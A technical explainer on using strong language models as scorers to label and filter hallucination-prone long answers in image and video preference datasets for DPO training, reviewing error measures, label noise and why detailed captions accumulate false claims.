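# Using a strong language model to score and filter hallucinations in long answers for multimodal preference data

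## What a multimodal preference dataset is and what the scorer does in it

Each entry in a multimodal preference dataset consists of a prompt that contains an image or video, two answers to the prompt, and a label for which answer is better. Developers use these datasets to train vision-language models, which take images or video and text as input and answer in text. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey of the field, lists reducing hallucination among the central goals of this data. A hallucination is a statement in an answer that the image or video contradicts or does not support.

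Suppose the image is a photograph of a market stall, and the prompt asks for a detailed description. A model writes:

> A woman in a green apron stands behind a fruit stall. Crates of oranges and lemons cover the table. A set of metal scales sits at the left end. Two customers wait in front, one with a cloth bag. A brown dog lies under the table. The sky is overcast.

On a second try the same model writes:

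> A woman in a green apron stands behind a fruit stall. Crates of oranges and lemons cover the table, and a handwritten sign gives the price of the oranges. A set of metal scales sits at the left end. Two customers wait in front, and one is handing the woman a banknote. A brown dog lies under the table. Several bicycles lean against the wall behind her.

The sign is in the photograph, but the banknote and the bicycles are not, so the second answer contains two hallucinations. The first answer contains none, but it has an omission because it does not mention the sign, which is visible and relevant. The two answers become a preference pair once someone labels one "chosen" and the other "rejected". If the aim is fewer hallucinations, the first should be chosen. Someone who had not looked closely at the photograph might well pick the second because it offers more detail, and judge models, which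 assess other models' answers, tend to make the same choice.

The bicycles are an object hallucination. Calling the apron red would be an attribute hallucination, placing the scales at the right end would be a relation hallucination, and counting three customers would be a number hallucination. Answers about video can also get events wrong, by describing an action that nobody performs or putting real actions in the wrong order. *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (Chen, Mahmood and Dras, 2026) also counts camera errors, such as calling a zoom out a zoom in.

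The most common type of hallucination depends on the models and on how researchers categorize the errors. In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), annotators corrected model answers averaging 64.4 words and fixed an average of 2.65 passages per answer. Objects made up 41.2% of the corrections and attributes 10.0%. In the newer *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), attributes are the leading category for many models. The two groups defined their categories differently, which may explain part of the shift. The overall rate of hallucination has fallen. In *HalDec-Bench*, 26.6% of the sentences from ShareGPT, an older captioning model, contained hallucinations, compared with 6.5% of those from GPT-5.

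Omissions need to be counted separately from hallucinations. *NOAH* (2025), a benchmark for video captions, has separate rates for captions with at least one hallucinated event and captions with at least one omitted event. The evaluation in *video-SALMONN 2* (2025) uses a list of atomic events, the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves (called atomic claims in work on images). GPT-3.5 compares each caption with the list and counts the events the caption omits, the events it gets wrong, and the events that appear only in the caption. The last two counts together form the hallucination rate.

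Splitting an answer into claims allows two further measures. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that are true. Coverage is the share of a reference's content that the answer mentions. The reference is a text that the builder takes as a true account of the image or video. The first market answer has perfect precision but incomplete coverage. The second has slightly more coverage because it mentions the sign, but two false claims lower its precision.

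### What training does with the label

The usual way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it for text models, and it is still the starting point for work on object hallucination such as *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026). Earlier methods first fitted a separate reward model to the labels and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. DPO trains on the pairs directly. With an image in the prompt, as Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, write it, and averaged over the dataset, the loss is

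$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \text{where}\quad r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid m,x)}$$

Here m is the image or video, x is the text of the prompt, y_w is the chosen answer and y_l is the rejected one. 𝒟 is the dataset, and 𝔼 is the average over it. π_θ is the model being trained, with adjustable weights θ, and π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before training. π(y | m, x) is the probability a model assigns to the whole answer y, given the image or video and the prompt. The number β controls how strongly the loss keeps π_θ close to π_ref, and 0.1 is a common value. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

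The fraction divides an answer's current probability by its probability before training. Rafailov and colleagues treat β times the logarithm of that fraction, r(y), as the model's implicit reward for the answer. The σ term is then the predicted probability that the chosen answer is preferred to the rejected one, and the loss falls as that probability rises. At the first step the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both rewards are zero and every pair has the same loss, log 2 or about 0.69.

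The formula has no term for whether an answer describes the image correctly. If a labeller carelessly swaps the market answers, y_w and y_l change places, and the loss raises the probability of the banknote and the bicycles relative to the truthful description. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words), and as Yu and colleagues point out, standard DPO treats every passage in that sum alike, including the sentences about the bicycles and the dog. The opening sentence is identical in both answers, so its two terms cancel exactly, and most of the training signal comes from the passages that differ, which contain the invented details.

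The correct label has a drawback too, because it makes the model less likely to produce the true remark about the sign. In *Beyond Seeing*, Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open vision-language model, on preference pairs meant to reduce hallucination. Its coverage score on the AMBER benchmark fell from 51.7 to between 49.6 and 50.4. This average cannot show which true details disappeared, but a drop is what one would expect.

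Wrong labels also affect training more than right ones once the model has started to learn the correct preference. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient of the loss weights each pair by σ(reward of the rejected answer − reward of the chosen answer). If the model already favours the truthful answer by a reward gap of 2, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of about 0.12. The same pair with its label swapped has a weight of about 0.88, roughly seven times as much.

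DPO only widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the chosen answer's probability can fall while this gap grows, with the lost probability going to answers outside the pair. In one test, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals cut its refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. The effect was stronger when the model represented the two answers in similar ways internally. These were text models, but anyone building hallucination pairs has reason to worry that the same thing might happen with image descriptions that differ by a few words.

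In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) estimate that 20 to 40% of the labels in typical text preference data are wrong. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on summaries and dialogue, treated a larger reward model's judgments as correct, and corrupted the labels at controlled rates. They measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model beat its untrained version. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, a further 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little when 45% of the labels were wrong.

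This tolerance fits a theoretical result in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025). For a simplified model of the data, they prove that error on new pairs stays near zero despite flipped labels if the preferences are well separated and the dataset is large enough. The number of pairs needed rises steeply when the preferences are poorly separated, and two long descriptions that agree on nearly everything seem closer to that case.

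### The steps of the filtering job

A judge model becomes a scorer when someone uses its scores to make or filter a training set. *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024) describes this whole process for video questions, and its figures give a sense of the scale.

1. Sample several answers to each prompt. Zhang and colleagues took 20,000 questions about videos and had their own model answer each one six times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. That gave 120,000 answers.
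2. Give the scorer evidence. An image-seeing scorer gets the image or video frames; a text-only scorer gets a reference instead. Zhang and colleagues used ChatGPT as a text-only scorer and supplied a detailed caption of the video, along with the question and a correct answer.
3. Score the answers. ChatGPT wrote a short explanation and then a number from 1 to 5 for factual agreement and overall quality.
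4. Select pairs and discard the rest. For each question, Zhang and colleagues drew one answer at random from those scoring 3 or more and one from those scoring below 3. They dropped a question if all six answers fell on the same side, and about 17,000 pairs remained.
5. Train. They ran DPO for three passes over the pairs, roughly 420 steps.
6. Test the trained model on questions that played no part in the filtering. Average accuracy on three video question sets rose from 62.65% to 70.75%.

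The last figure is weaker evidence about hallucination than it looks. Zhang and colleagues themselves complain that the correct answers in those question sets are single words, which makes it hard to check a long answer for invented details.

### From human labels to model labels

In 2023, people labelled the data. For M-HalDetect, Gunjal, Yin and Bas had annotators mark the errors in detailed image descriptions. Saito and colleagues count about 14,000 sentences in the dataset, all from a single vision-language model. To train LLaVA-RLHF, *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) asked crowdworkers to compare two answers and pick the one with fewer hallucinations, considering helpfulness only if neither answer had any. The 10,000 comparisons cost about $3,000 and were used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

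Yu and colleagues objected to labelling long answers by comparing them, because each of two detailed descriptions tends to have its own strengths and mistakes, and their annotators often could not agree on which was better. So they asked people to rewrite only the false passages, and paired each original with its corrected version. Training on about 1,400 of these pairs reduced the share of answers containing an object hallucination from 33.6% to 21.9% in human evaluation, though 55.5% of answers still had at least one hallucination of any type.

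Correction by hand is slow, and vision-capable models soon took over much of the labelling. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) covers 82,400 prompts. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, rated four answers to each prompt for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image, and ethics. This cost $0.004 per prompt, or about $330 in total. Li and colleagues list LLaVA-RLHF at 50 cents per sample, which is higher than Sun and colleagues' own figures imply, but GPT-4V labelling is far cheaper by either estimate. *Silkie* (2023), an early paper on the same data, compared training on a subset of these labels with training on the human corrections from RLHF-V, and found more consistent gains from the GPT-4V labels on four benchmarks. Those benchmarks covered general ability as well as hallucination, so the result does not show which labels are better at removing false details.

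Li and colleagues also checked GPT-4V against people on 200 comparisons. It agreed with the human choice 76% of the time, as often as the humans agreed with each other. That is a respectable result, but the annotators were judging overall quality, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4V caught answers describing objects that weren't in the image.

For video, Zhang and colleagues cut the cost further by giving the cheaper ChatGPT captions instead of frames. They reported a cost of under $20, based on a price of $1.50 per million tokens. At that price, $20 buys about 110 tokens for each of the 120,000 answers, which is too few for a detailed caption, so the full cost was probably higher. GPT-4V had also generated the captions beforehand, at a separate cost.

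### Ranking answers and discarding pairs

A scorer may do either of two jobs, which require different judgments. It may rank the answers to one prompt, which determines which of them the model is trained to prefer, or it may decide whether to discard a pair before training.

A correct ranking can still produce a bad pair. If a third description of the market stall had five invented details, the second answer, with its banknote and bicycles, would be better, and a scorer would be right to mark it "chosen". But training on that pair would still raise the probability of the bicycles relative to the content of the third answer. To catch this, the scorer has to check whether the better answer is good enough to imitate, which a comparison between the two answers can't establish.

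Li and colleagues mostly use the scores to rank answers. They average the three ratings, mark the answer with the higher average as chosen, and drop ties. An answer can therefore be chosen for its helpfulness even if it is less faithful to the image than the other one. Zhang and colleagues use a single score with a cut-off at 3, which both orders the pair and sets a minimum for the chosen answer.

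Filters often discard pairs with a small score margin, which is the difference in score between the two answers. Gao and colleagues tested a similar rule that kept only pairs whose labels were sufficiently certain. It helped when wrong labels were concentrated in pairs of answers of similar quality, even at a threshold that discarded more than half the data. It did not help when labels were flipped at random, and a very strict threshold made the model worse because too few pairs remained. The certainty estimates came from the same reward model that defined the correct labels in the experiment. No such model is available when filtering real data, so the benefit in practice is likely to be smaller.

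In a recent example, Alqahtani and colleagues used model judges only to discard pairs. They started from 8,386 published pairs whose order was already fixed and showed each pair, with its image, to two inexpensive judges, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini. The judges checked whether the chosen answer clearly improved on the rejected one, kept the essential true content and added no important hallucination. These checks matter because a rewritten "chosen" answer can keep the original error or introduce a new one. A pair was kept if either judge approved it, and 568 pairs failed. A small model then tried to repair the chosen answers in those pairs, and 244 repairs passed a second check, leaving 8,062 pairs for training.

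When Alqahtani and colleagues added two worked examples to the judges' instructions, the number of rejected pairs rose from 568 to 1,254 on the same data. The stricter filter did not produce a better model. On Object HalBench, which measures how often image descriptions mention objects that are not there, the untrained model scored 53.0 (lower is better). Plain DPO on all the original pairs, without filtering, achieved most of the improvement, bringing the score to 37.67. The lenient filter brought it to 36.0 and the strict one to 40.33. The filtered runs also used a modified loss, and each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of two or three points are weak evidence of the filter's effect.

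## Why long, detailed answers contain more false statements

An answer that makes more claims has more chances to be wrong, even if the model is as accurate in its twentieth sentence as in its first. Many researchers think models also become less accurate as they write, but the evidence is mixed, partly because studies that report "more hallucination" in longer answers often measure different things.

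### Three measures of error

Researchers commonly report the share of answers that contain at least one error, the average number of errors per answer, or the share of claims (or sentences) that are false. The market answer with the banknote and the bicycles has two errors in six sentences. If the model had added six more true sentences, the first two measures would not change, but the share of false sentences in that answer would fall from one in three to one in six.

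If each sentence is false with probability p, independently of the others, an answer of n sentences has np false sentences on average. The chance that it has at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The table applies this to the sentence error rates of GPT-5 (6.5%) and the older ShareGPT (26.6%) in HalDec-Bench.

| Sentences in the answer | False sentences at 6.5% | Chance of at least one | False sentences at 26.6% | Chance of at least one |
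|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 6.5% | 0.27 | 26.6% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 29% | 1.33 | 79% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 49% | 2.66 | 95% |
| 20 | 1.30 | 74% | 5.32 | 99.8% |

Even at the lower rate, about half of all ten-sentence answers contain at least one mistake. A filter that accepts only flawless answers therefore tends to keep short ones, whether or not the model makes more mistakes per sentence in long answers.

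The independence assumption ignores the way errors cluster. Suppose half the images are easy and produce no errors, while sentences about the other half are false 13% of the time. The average error rate is still 6.5%, so a ten-sentence answer still has 0.65 false sentences on average, but only 38% of answers contain an error instead of 49%. In the extreme case, 6.5% of answers are entirely false and the rest contain no errors. Errors can also cluster because a model builds on its own mistakes, for example by inventing a banknote and then describing the change.

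The formula also assumes that a sentence is equally likely to be false wherever it appears in the answer, but this assumption matters much less. If the first five sentences each have a 2% chance of being false and the last five each have an 11% chance, the chance of at least one error is 49.5%, compared with 48.9% if every sentence has a 6.5% chance. The share of answers with an error is therefore almost no help in finding where the errors are.

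Different measures can also rank the same two models in opposite orders. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and the newer Qwen2-VL-7B on the AMBER benchmark. Qwen2-VL did better on the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image (6.6%, compared with 11.2% for LLaVA-1.5), but slightly worse on the share of answers that contained a hallucination (50.3%, compared with 47.9%). This is probably because Qwen2-VL names more things, as its coverage score was 71.8 and LLaVA-1.5's was 50.2.

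### Where in an answer the errors come

Early work mostly measured how many answers contained at least one error. In *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested three models with different prompts. On average, 26.3% of answers contained hallucinations when the prompt asked for a caption, and 34.0% did when it asked for a description. When they raised the maximum length for one model, mPLUG-Owl, from 128 to 1,024 tokens, the share rose from 33.1% to 37.0%. These measurements were rough, since the language model that judged the answers agreed with human labels only 61% of the time. A constant error rate per sentence could also explain both increases, because longer answers have more sentences that could be wrong. But when Wang and colleagues read some of the longest answers, they noticed that the errors tended to come towards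 the end.

Zheng and colleagues examined that pattern systematically. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4 to describe 500 random photographs from COCO, a public dataset with labels for 80 kinds of object. For every object in an answer they computed a relative position score,

$$\text{position score}=\frac{\text{position of the object in the answer}}{\text{length of the answer}}$$

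so that an object halfway through scores 0.5. In all three models, invented objects were concentrated later in the answer than real ones.

A second test, which used the position score alone to detect invented objects, gives a clearer idea of the effect's size. It measured success with AUROC, which here is the probability that a random invented object gets a higher score than a random real one. Position alone reached about 71% for each model, where chance is 50%, so invented objects clearly tend to come late. The test also flagged only the very latest objects, with the cut-off set so that 5% of the real objects were flagged by mistake. This caught 4.3% of the invented objects for LLaVA-1.5 and 4.8% for Qwen-VL-Chat, no better than flagging objects at random. It did noticeably better only for MiniGPT-4, at 12.2%. In the other two models, then, the last few objects are no more likely to be invented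 than the average one.

These models all date from 2023, and the study covers only objects. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied six models, including LLaVA-1.5 and versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, on 198 images with long human descriptions. They divided each caption into quarters by sentence and checked each sentence against claims taken from the human description. A sentence counted as supported if it matched at least one claim, contradicted if it matched none and conflicted with at least one, and generic if it did neither.

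Contradictions were most common in the middle of the captions. Averaged over the six models, about 37% of the first quarter was contradicted, 47% of the middle half and 39% of the last quarter. These shares are weighted so that sentences about fine detail count for more. In three of the models, including LLaVA-1.5, the last quarter had slightly fewer contradictions than the first. Generic text rose from 10% of the first quarter to 28% of the last. Hu and colleagues conclude that models risk more errors by describing fine detail in the middle of a caption, then end with generic remarks about, for example, the calm atmosphere.

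Hu and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Zheng and colleagues, but the two studies count inventions differently. If a caption ends with bicycles against a wall and the human description mentions neither, Hu and colleagues' procedure labels the sentence generic because it doesn't conflict with the description. Zheng and colleagues would count the bicycles as an invented object. LLaVA-1.5, the only model in both studies, had the largest rise in generic text, 38 percentage points. Some of that text may well be the late inventions that Zheng and colleagues found. Hu and colleagues note that the generic category can include correct details missing from the reference, but it can also include false details that the reference doesn't contradict.

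The absolute figures from this study may also be too high. A contradiction rate above a third, even in opening sentences, is far higher than the sentence error rates in HalDec-Bench. Differences in models and weighting could explain some of this, but so could mistakes or gaps in the human descriptions, which can make true sentences look false. As a control, Hu and colleagues ran the human descriptions through the same procedure and found almost no contradictions, but this is a weak check because they compared each description with claims extracted from that same description. Checking a second person's caption against each description would have been a better test.

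### Running out of things to describe

Zheng and colleagues suspected that length was a proxy for how much the model had left to describe. They tested this by changing the context for 50 COCO images. In one experiment, they cropped each image to a central square about a third of its original area and relabelled the remaining objects by hand. In the other, they left the image unchanged, added two sentences of description to the prompt, and asked for further details. In both experiments, the invented objects appeared earlier in the answer.

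A follow-up experiment compared prompts containing zero, one or two sentences of image description, all padded to four sentences to keep their lengths similar. The more of the image the prompt described, the earlier hallucinations appeared in the answer. This is hard to explain if errors simply build up with the number of words written.

The experiments allow a simpler interpretation. A model might list eight real objects and then invent two. If the prompt already covers four of the real ones, the answer contains the other four and the same two inventions, which now begin two thirds of the way through instead of four fifths. The position score falls although the model invented nothing extra. So the results support the idea that inventions begin when the real content runs out, but they don't establish that the model invents more to make up the shortfall. Cropping also cuts through objects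 at the edges, which could make them harder to recognise.

Zheng and colleagues propose two causes, which they call coherence and completeness.

Coherence is the pressure to stay consistent with the text so far without repeating it. A model that has described the stall, the scales and the customers must add something new about the same scene. The hypothesis is that these demands split the model's attention. Attention weights measure how strongly a model draws on each part of its input, including each region of the image, as it writes a word. The weights tended to concentrate on the right region for real objects but were scattered for invented ones. Two invented objects in the same answer also tended to have similar attention patterns, as if the model had drawn on the same uninformative areas each time.

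This similarity can be used to detect hallucinated objects. Zheng and colleagues added the words "There is also" to a finished answer and let the model name one more object, which was probably hallucinated. They then looked for earlier objects with a similar attention pattern. AUROC was 82.3% for LLaVA-1.5, 76.6% for MiniGPT-4 and 76.2% for Qwen-VL-Chat, better than position alone in every case. The correlation doesn't show that the conflict between consistency and novelty scattered the attention, because the attention pattern might look the same when a model has simply failed to find an object.

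Completeness is the pressure to produce a full description. Once a model has described everything it recognises, the argument goes, it adds things that usually belong in such a scene. One piece of evidence comes from asking models to imagine what might lie just outside the frame. The objects they imagined overlapped with the ones they invented in ordinary descriptions. A detector using this overlap reached an AUROC of 77.5% for LLaVA-1.5 and 81.3% for Qwen-VL-Chat, but only 60.5% for MiniGPT-4. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lower score to MiniGPT-4's weaker ability to follow instructions.

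The other evidence comes from giving each model five different prompts for the same image and recording which invented objects came back. Objects that turned up in only one of the five answers made up about 30% of all appearances, a total in which an object that occurs in all five answers counts five times. If the remaining 70% all came from objects that appeared twice, 46% of the distinct invented objects would be one-offs. If it all came from objects that appeared five times, 68% would be. So about half or more of the distinct invented objects may occur only once. The smaller group that recurs is the problem for a dataset builder, because several samples from one model can contain the same invented object.

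### Reliance on the model's own text

A related explanation is that the model relies less on the image as its answer gets longer. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated more objects when they raised the limit on its output length. They reasoned that the image occupies a fixed number of tokens, so its share of the model's context shrinks with each new sentence.

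Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024) make a similar suggestion, as a hypothesis, in *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*. They had annotators mark the invented objects in long descriptions by LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, and then tried several ways of detecting them automatically. One method used the probability the model had assigned to the object's name, and had an AUROC of 57.5%, only slightly better than chance. Another generated 40 captions of the same image and counted how often the object appeared, which reached 73.5%. Neither could detect invented objects after about the 192nd token, by which point the model's confidence was apparently as high for invented objects as for real ones.

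Lee and colleagues then asked the same model whether each object was in the photo, without showing it the description, and AUROC rose to 81.4%. This fits the hypothesis, since the text that might have misled the model is absent. The evidence is indirect, however, because a yes-or-no question about one object may be easier for other reasons. The method is also not accurate enough to be a usable filter, since catching 95% of the hallucinated objects would mean wrongly flagging 71.7% of the real ones.

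Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, found the same difference between long descriptions and short answers. They asked two models yes-or-no questions about statements in their own captions and checked 100 of each model's answers by hand. When LLaVA-1.5 answered "no" to a question about an object it had just described, the answer was correct 94% of the time, compared with 80% for attributes and 77% for relations. When these answers were correct, the model could evidently detect the error even though its own caption contained it.

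These percentages cover only the inventions that the model denied, not those it would confirm, and other work suggests it could confirm a lot. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) asked five models about objects that were absent from an image but would have suited it, such as a baseball cap at a baseball game. On the questions built from COCO's own labels, LLaVA-1.5 correctly said no 54.6% of the time, InternVL3.5-8B 64.9% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 81.5%. When the absent objects had nothing to do with the scene, the same models were right between 91% and 97% of the time. They also recognised objects that were present at least 94% of the time. The errors were concentrated on plausible absent objects, which a general failure to recognise objects can't explain.

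The models did worse still when the question implied that the object was present, for instance by asking what logo was on the cap. Qwen2.5-VL pointed out the false assumption in 64.8% of cases, InternVL3.5 in 41.6% and LLaVA-1.5 in 6.3%. Khayatan and colleagues studied users' questions rather than long answers, but a sentence the model has already written could plausibly affect it in much the same way, by serving as a premise for later sentences.

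The simplest version of the theory, that the model pays less and less attention to the image, has less support. Zheng and colleagues measured the share of attention that went to the image as the model wrote each object's name, and used it to predict which objects were invented. AUROC was 44.9% for LLaVA-1.5, slightly worse than guessing, 57.3% for Qwen-VL-Chat and 64.3% for MiniGPT-4. These results don't rule the theory out, because attention weights are an imperfect guide to what influences a model, but they do suggest that what the model attends to within the image matters more than how much total attention the image gets.

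Two experiments reduced errors without shortening answers, which suggests that length itself does not produce them. Zheng and colleagues identified the objects each model was likely to invent and lowered their probability during writing. The share of LLaVA-1.5 captions with an invented object fell from 52.2% to 41.6%, while the average length hardly changed (100.8 before, 100.0 after). Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a Qwen3-VL model for supported details in the middle of a caption and penalise it for empty sentences at the end. On one of the two image sets, its captions grew from 257 to 412 tokens, but the share of contradicted sentences in the last quarter fell from 29.8% to 23.5%. The training reward came from the same kind of claim checking as this measure, so some improvement was expected, but a judge not used in training also supported the main comparison.

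In a variant of that training, Hu and colleagues simply gave content more weight the later it came. Generic text at the end decreased a little further, but 29.1% of the last quarter was contradicted, almost as much as before training. Pressure to keep adding specific details led the model to add false ones.

The randomness that builders use to get varied answers to a prompt can also increase false statements. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, it raised the share of LLaVA-1.5's object mentions that were invented from 14.6% to 18.8%, although the captions were only about 4% longer.

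### Comparing models that write at different lengths

Whether models that write longer captions are less accurate than models that write short ones is a separate question from what happens within an answer. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (Leavitt, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 small models on DetailCaps, a captioning benchmark of 4,870 images with three reference descriptions each. The team works at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, and the paper promotes curation as a way to get shorter answers.

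Two methods of measuring hallucination gave incompatible results. The first counted a caption's content words as unsupported if they did not appear in the references. By this measure, models' hallucination rates were strongly correlated with the length of their captions (rank correlation +0.94). In the second method, a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each caption into claims and checked them against the references. The correlation was then −0.018, effectively zero.

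Word matching and claim checking both divide the number of supported items by the total, but their totals grow at different rates as a caption gets longer. Captions from Qwen3.5-4B averaged 5,229 characters and 18 claims, while those from InternVL3.5-4B averaged 752 characters and 13.3 claims. That is seven times as much text for only 1.35 times as many claims. Much of the extra text announced what the model would do next, such as identify the main subject or analyse the central figure. Words like "identify" and "analyse" rarely occur in a description of a photograph, so word matching counted each one as a hallucination. It ranked Qwen3.5-4B as the least accurate of the 14 models, with a precision of 0.313, while claim checking ranked it as the most accurate, with 0.879.

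This is good evidence against word matching, but weaker evidence that length is harmless. With only 14 models, a true correlation of around 0.5 in either direction could easily produce a result near zero. The models also differ in much more than length. If the more capable ones write longer captions, their greater accuracy could hide a tendency for each model to make more errors as its captions get longer. The judge had access only to the references, so it could not detect an error that the references shared. The team checked 200 of its verdicts against the images and found them generally sound, but they say that a study using a judge with access to the images might reach a different answer.

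The same paper has a more controlled comparison of two models with about 2 billion parameters each. They had the same architecture and training recipe, but one was trained on DatologyAI's curated data and the other on the standard version of the dataset. The last row of the table, which is not in the paper, is the number of errors divided by the share of claims that were false.

| | Curated data | Standard data |
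|---|---|---|
| Characters per caption | 993 | 2,449 |
| Errors per caption | 1.98 | 2.45 |
| Errors per 1,000 characters | 1.99 | 1.00 |
| Precision per claim | 0.833 | 0.815 |
| Implied checkable claims per caption | 11.9 | 13.2 |

The curated model makes 0.47 fewer errors per caption. To find out why, Leavitt and colleagues write the number of errors as length n times error rate r, and split the difference between the curated model (c) and the standard one (s) into two parts:

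$$n_c r_c - n_s r_s = (n_c-n_s)\,r_s + n_c\,(r_c-r_s)$$

With length measured in characters, the first part is (993 − 2,449) × 0.00100 = −1.46, the change in the count if the curated model had written less at the standard model's error rate. The second part is 993 × (0.00199 − 0.00100) = +0.99, the increase due to the curated model's higher error rate per character. The total change is −0.47.

Leavitt and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from brevity, and that per character the curated model's grounding is "essentially Mammoth's" (Mammoth is their name for the standard model). Their own figures contradict the second conclusion, since the curated model makes twice as many errors per character as the standard model. The two models' precision per claim is nearly equal, with the curated model slightly ahead.

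When the unit is claims instead of characters, the same formula gives about −0.26 for making fewer claims and −0.21 for making more accurate ones. Brevity then accounts for only a little over half of the improvement, and the rate effect changes sign. These figures are approximate because the calculation assumes that the reported precision pools the claims of all captions. The results differ between units because the curated model wrote 59% less text but made only about 10% fewer claims, so most of what it left out was padding.

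Padding distorts both text-based measures. It makes a caption look worse than it is under word matching, which counts the extra words as errors, and better than it is under errors per character, because it adds characters but no errors. Counting claims avoids both problems, as long as the judge ignores sentences that assert nothing about the image.

Longer captions often have better coverage. On a test of whether captions mentioned particular objects and details, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.805 and DatologyAI's curated 4B model scored 0.738. Qwen3.5-4B also had the highest average precision of the 14 models. But Leavitt and colleagues found that at least 70% of the claims were supported in 96.4% of the curated model's captions, compared with 93.2% of Qwen3.5-4B's. Which model comes out ahead can therefore depend on whether a filter uses a pass mark or averages precision.

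Results on video also suggest that a fuller description need not contain many more false statements. In *EVA-Cap*, Shi, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes video with sound, to describe more of the events in a clip. On the video-SALMONN 2 test set, the model's omission rate fell from 41.7% to 17.6%, while its hallucination rate rose only from 15.4% to 17.0%. Part of the gain came from describing sounds, which the original model often left out. Of the 13 models they compared, HumanOmniV2 had the lowest hallucination rate, 12.3%, but left out almost half of the events. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.3% and left out only 18.1% of the events.

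## Choosing what evidence the scorer sees

A scorer can check an answer against the image or video itself, a text that describes it, or both. This choice determines most of the cost and limits which errors the scorer can catch. If an answer mentions bicycles at a market stall but the caption doesn't, a scorer with only the caption can't determine whether the bicycles are hallucinated or the caption omitted them. A scorer with the photograph can check for the bicycles directly, provided it interprets the image correctly.

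### A detailed caption in place of the video

Zhang and colleagues introduced the caption method for video in 2024, in the pipeline they used to train LLaVA-Hound. They chose it mainly to save money. By their figures, GPT-4V cost $30 per million tokens, 20 times the price of ChatGPT, and several video frames use far more tokens than a paragraph of text. They therefore had GPT-4V describe each video once, and gave ChatGPT that description each time it scored an answer.

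1. Caption the videos. They took ten evenly spaced frames from each of 900,000 videos, and GPT-4V described each sequence. The prompt asked about changes over time, the attributes of objects and their positions, among other things.
2. Write the questions. ChatGPT read 80,000 of the captions and wrote three questions with answers for each, 240,000 in all.
3. Score and pair. For 20,000 of these questions, ChatGPT scored the trained model's answers against the caption and its own answer from step 2, and a cut-off at 3 separated chosen answers from rejected ones.

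The question, the "correct" answer and the evidence all come from the same caption, which the scoring prompt labels as ground truth. Suppose GPT-4V describes the green apron as red. ChatGPT may then write a question about the apron's colour with "red" as the correct answer. If the model answers "green", it gets a low score, and the resulting pair trains it to answer "red". Later steps can't reveal the mistake because the only one that uses the video is the model's own answering.

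Because ChatGPT wrote the questions from the captions, the caption usually contains the information needed to check a direct answer. This advantage is smaller for the extra details in a long answer, and it disappears if a builder applies the same method to a prompt such as "describe this video in detail".

Ten frames also contain no sound and miss many brief actions. In a one-minute video, they are about six seconds apart, so an action that lasts one second has roughly a one-in-six chance of appearing in any of them. If the model in training correctly mentions such an action, the caption is unlikely to support it.

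ChatGPT's single score covers relevance, accuracy, clarity and completeness, so a clear and complete answer can reach 3 despite a false detail. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter scale, from 0 to 6, when they evaluated captions with GPT-4V. Any caption with a hallucination gets 2 or less on that scale, however informative it is. In their 2024 abstract, they wrote about detecting hallucinations and assessing factuality. In the version published in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, they changed the corresponding phrases to "open-ended conversations" and "quality", which describe ChatGPT's score better.

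To check the method, they compared ChatGPT's scores with those of a GPT-4V judge that received the frames. They drew 200 videos from each of three sources, each with a question and two answers, one ChatGPT had preferred and one it had not. The API's filter removed some, leaving 490 videos. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47. Excluding ties, the two judges preferred the same answer in just over 70% of cases. More than 75% of ChatGPT's scores were within 1.31 points of GPT-4V's. Scores are whole numbers, so up to a quarter of them differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

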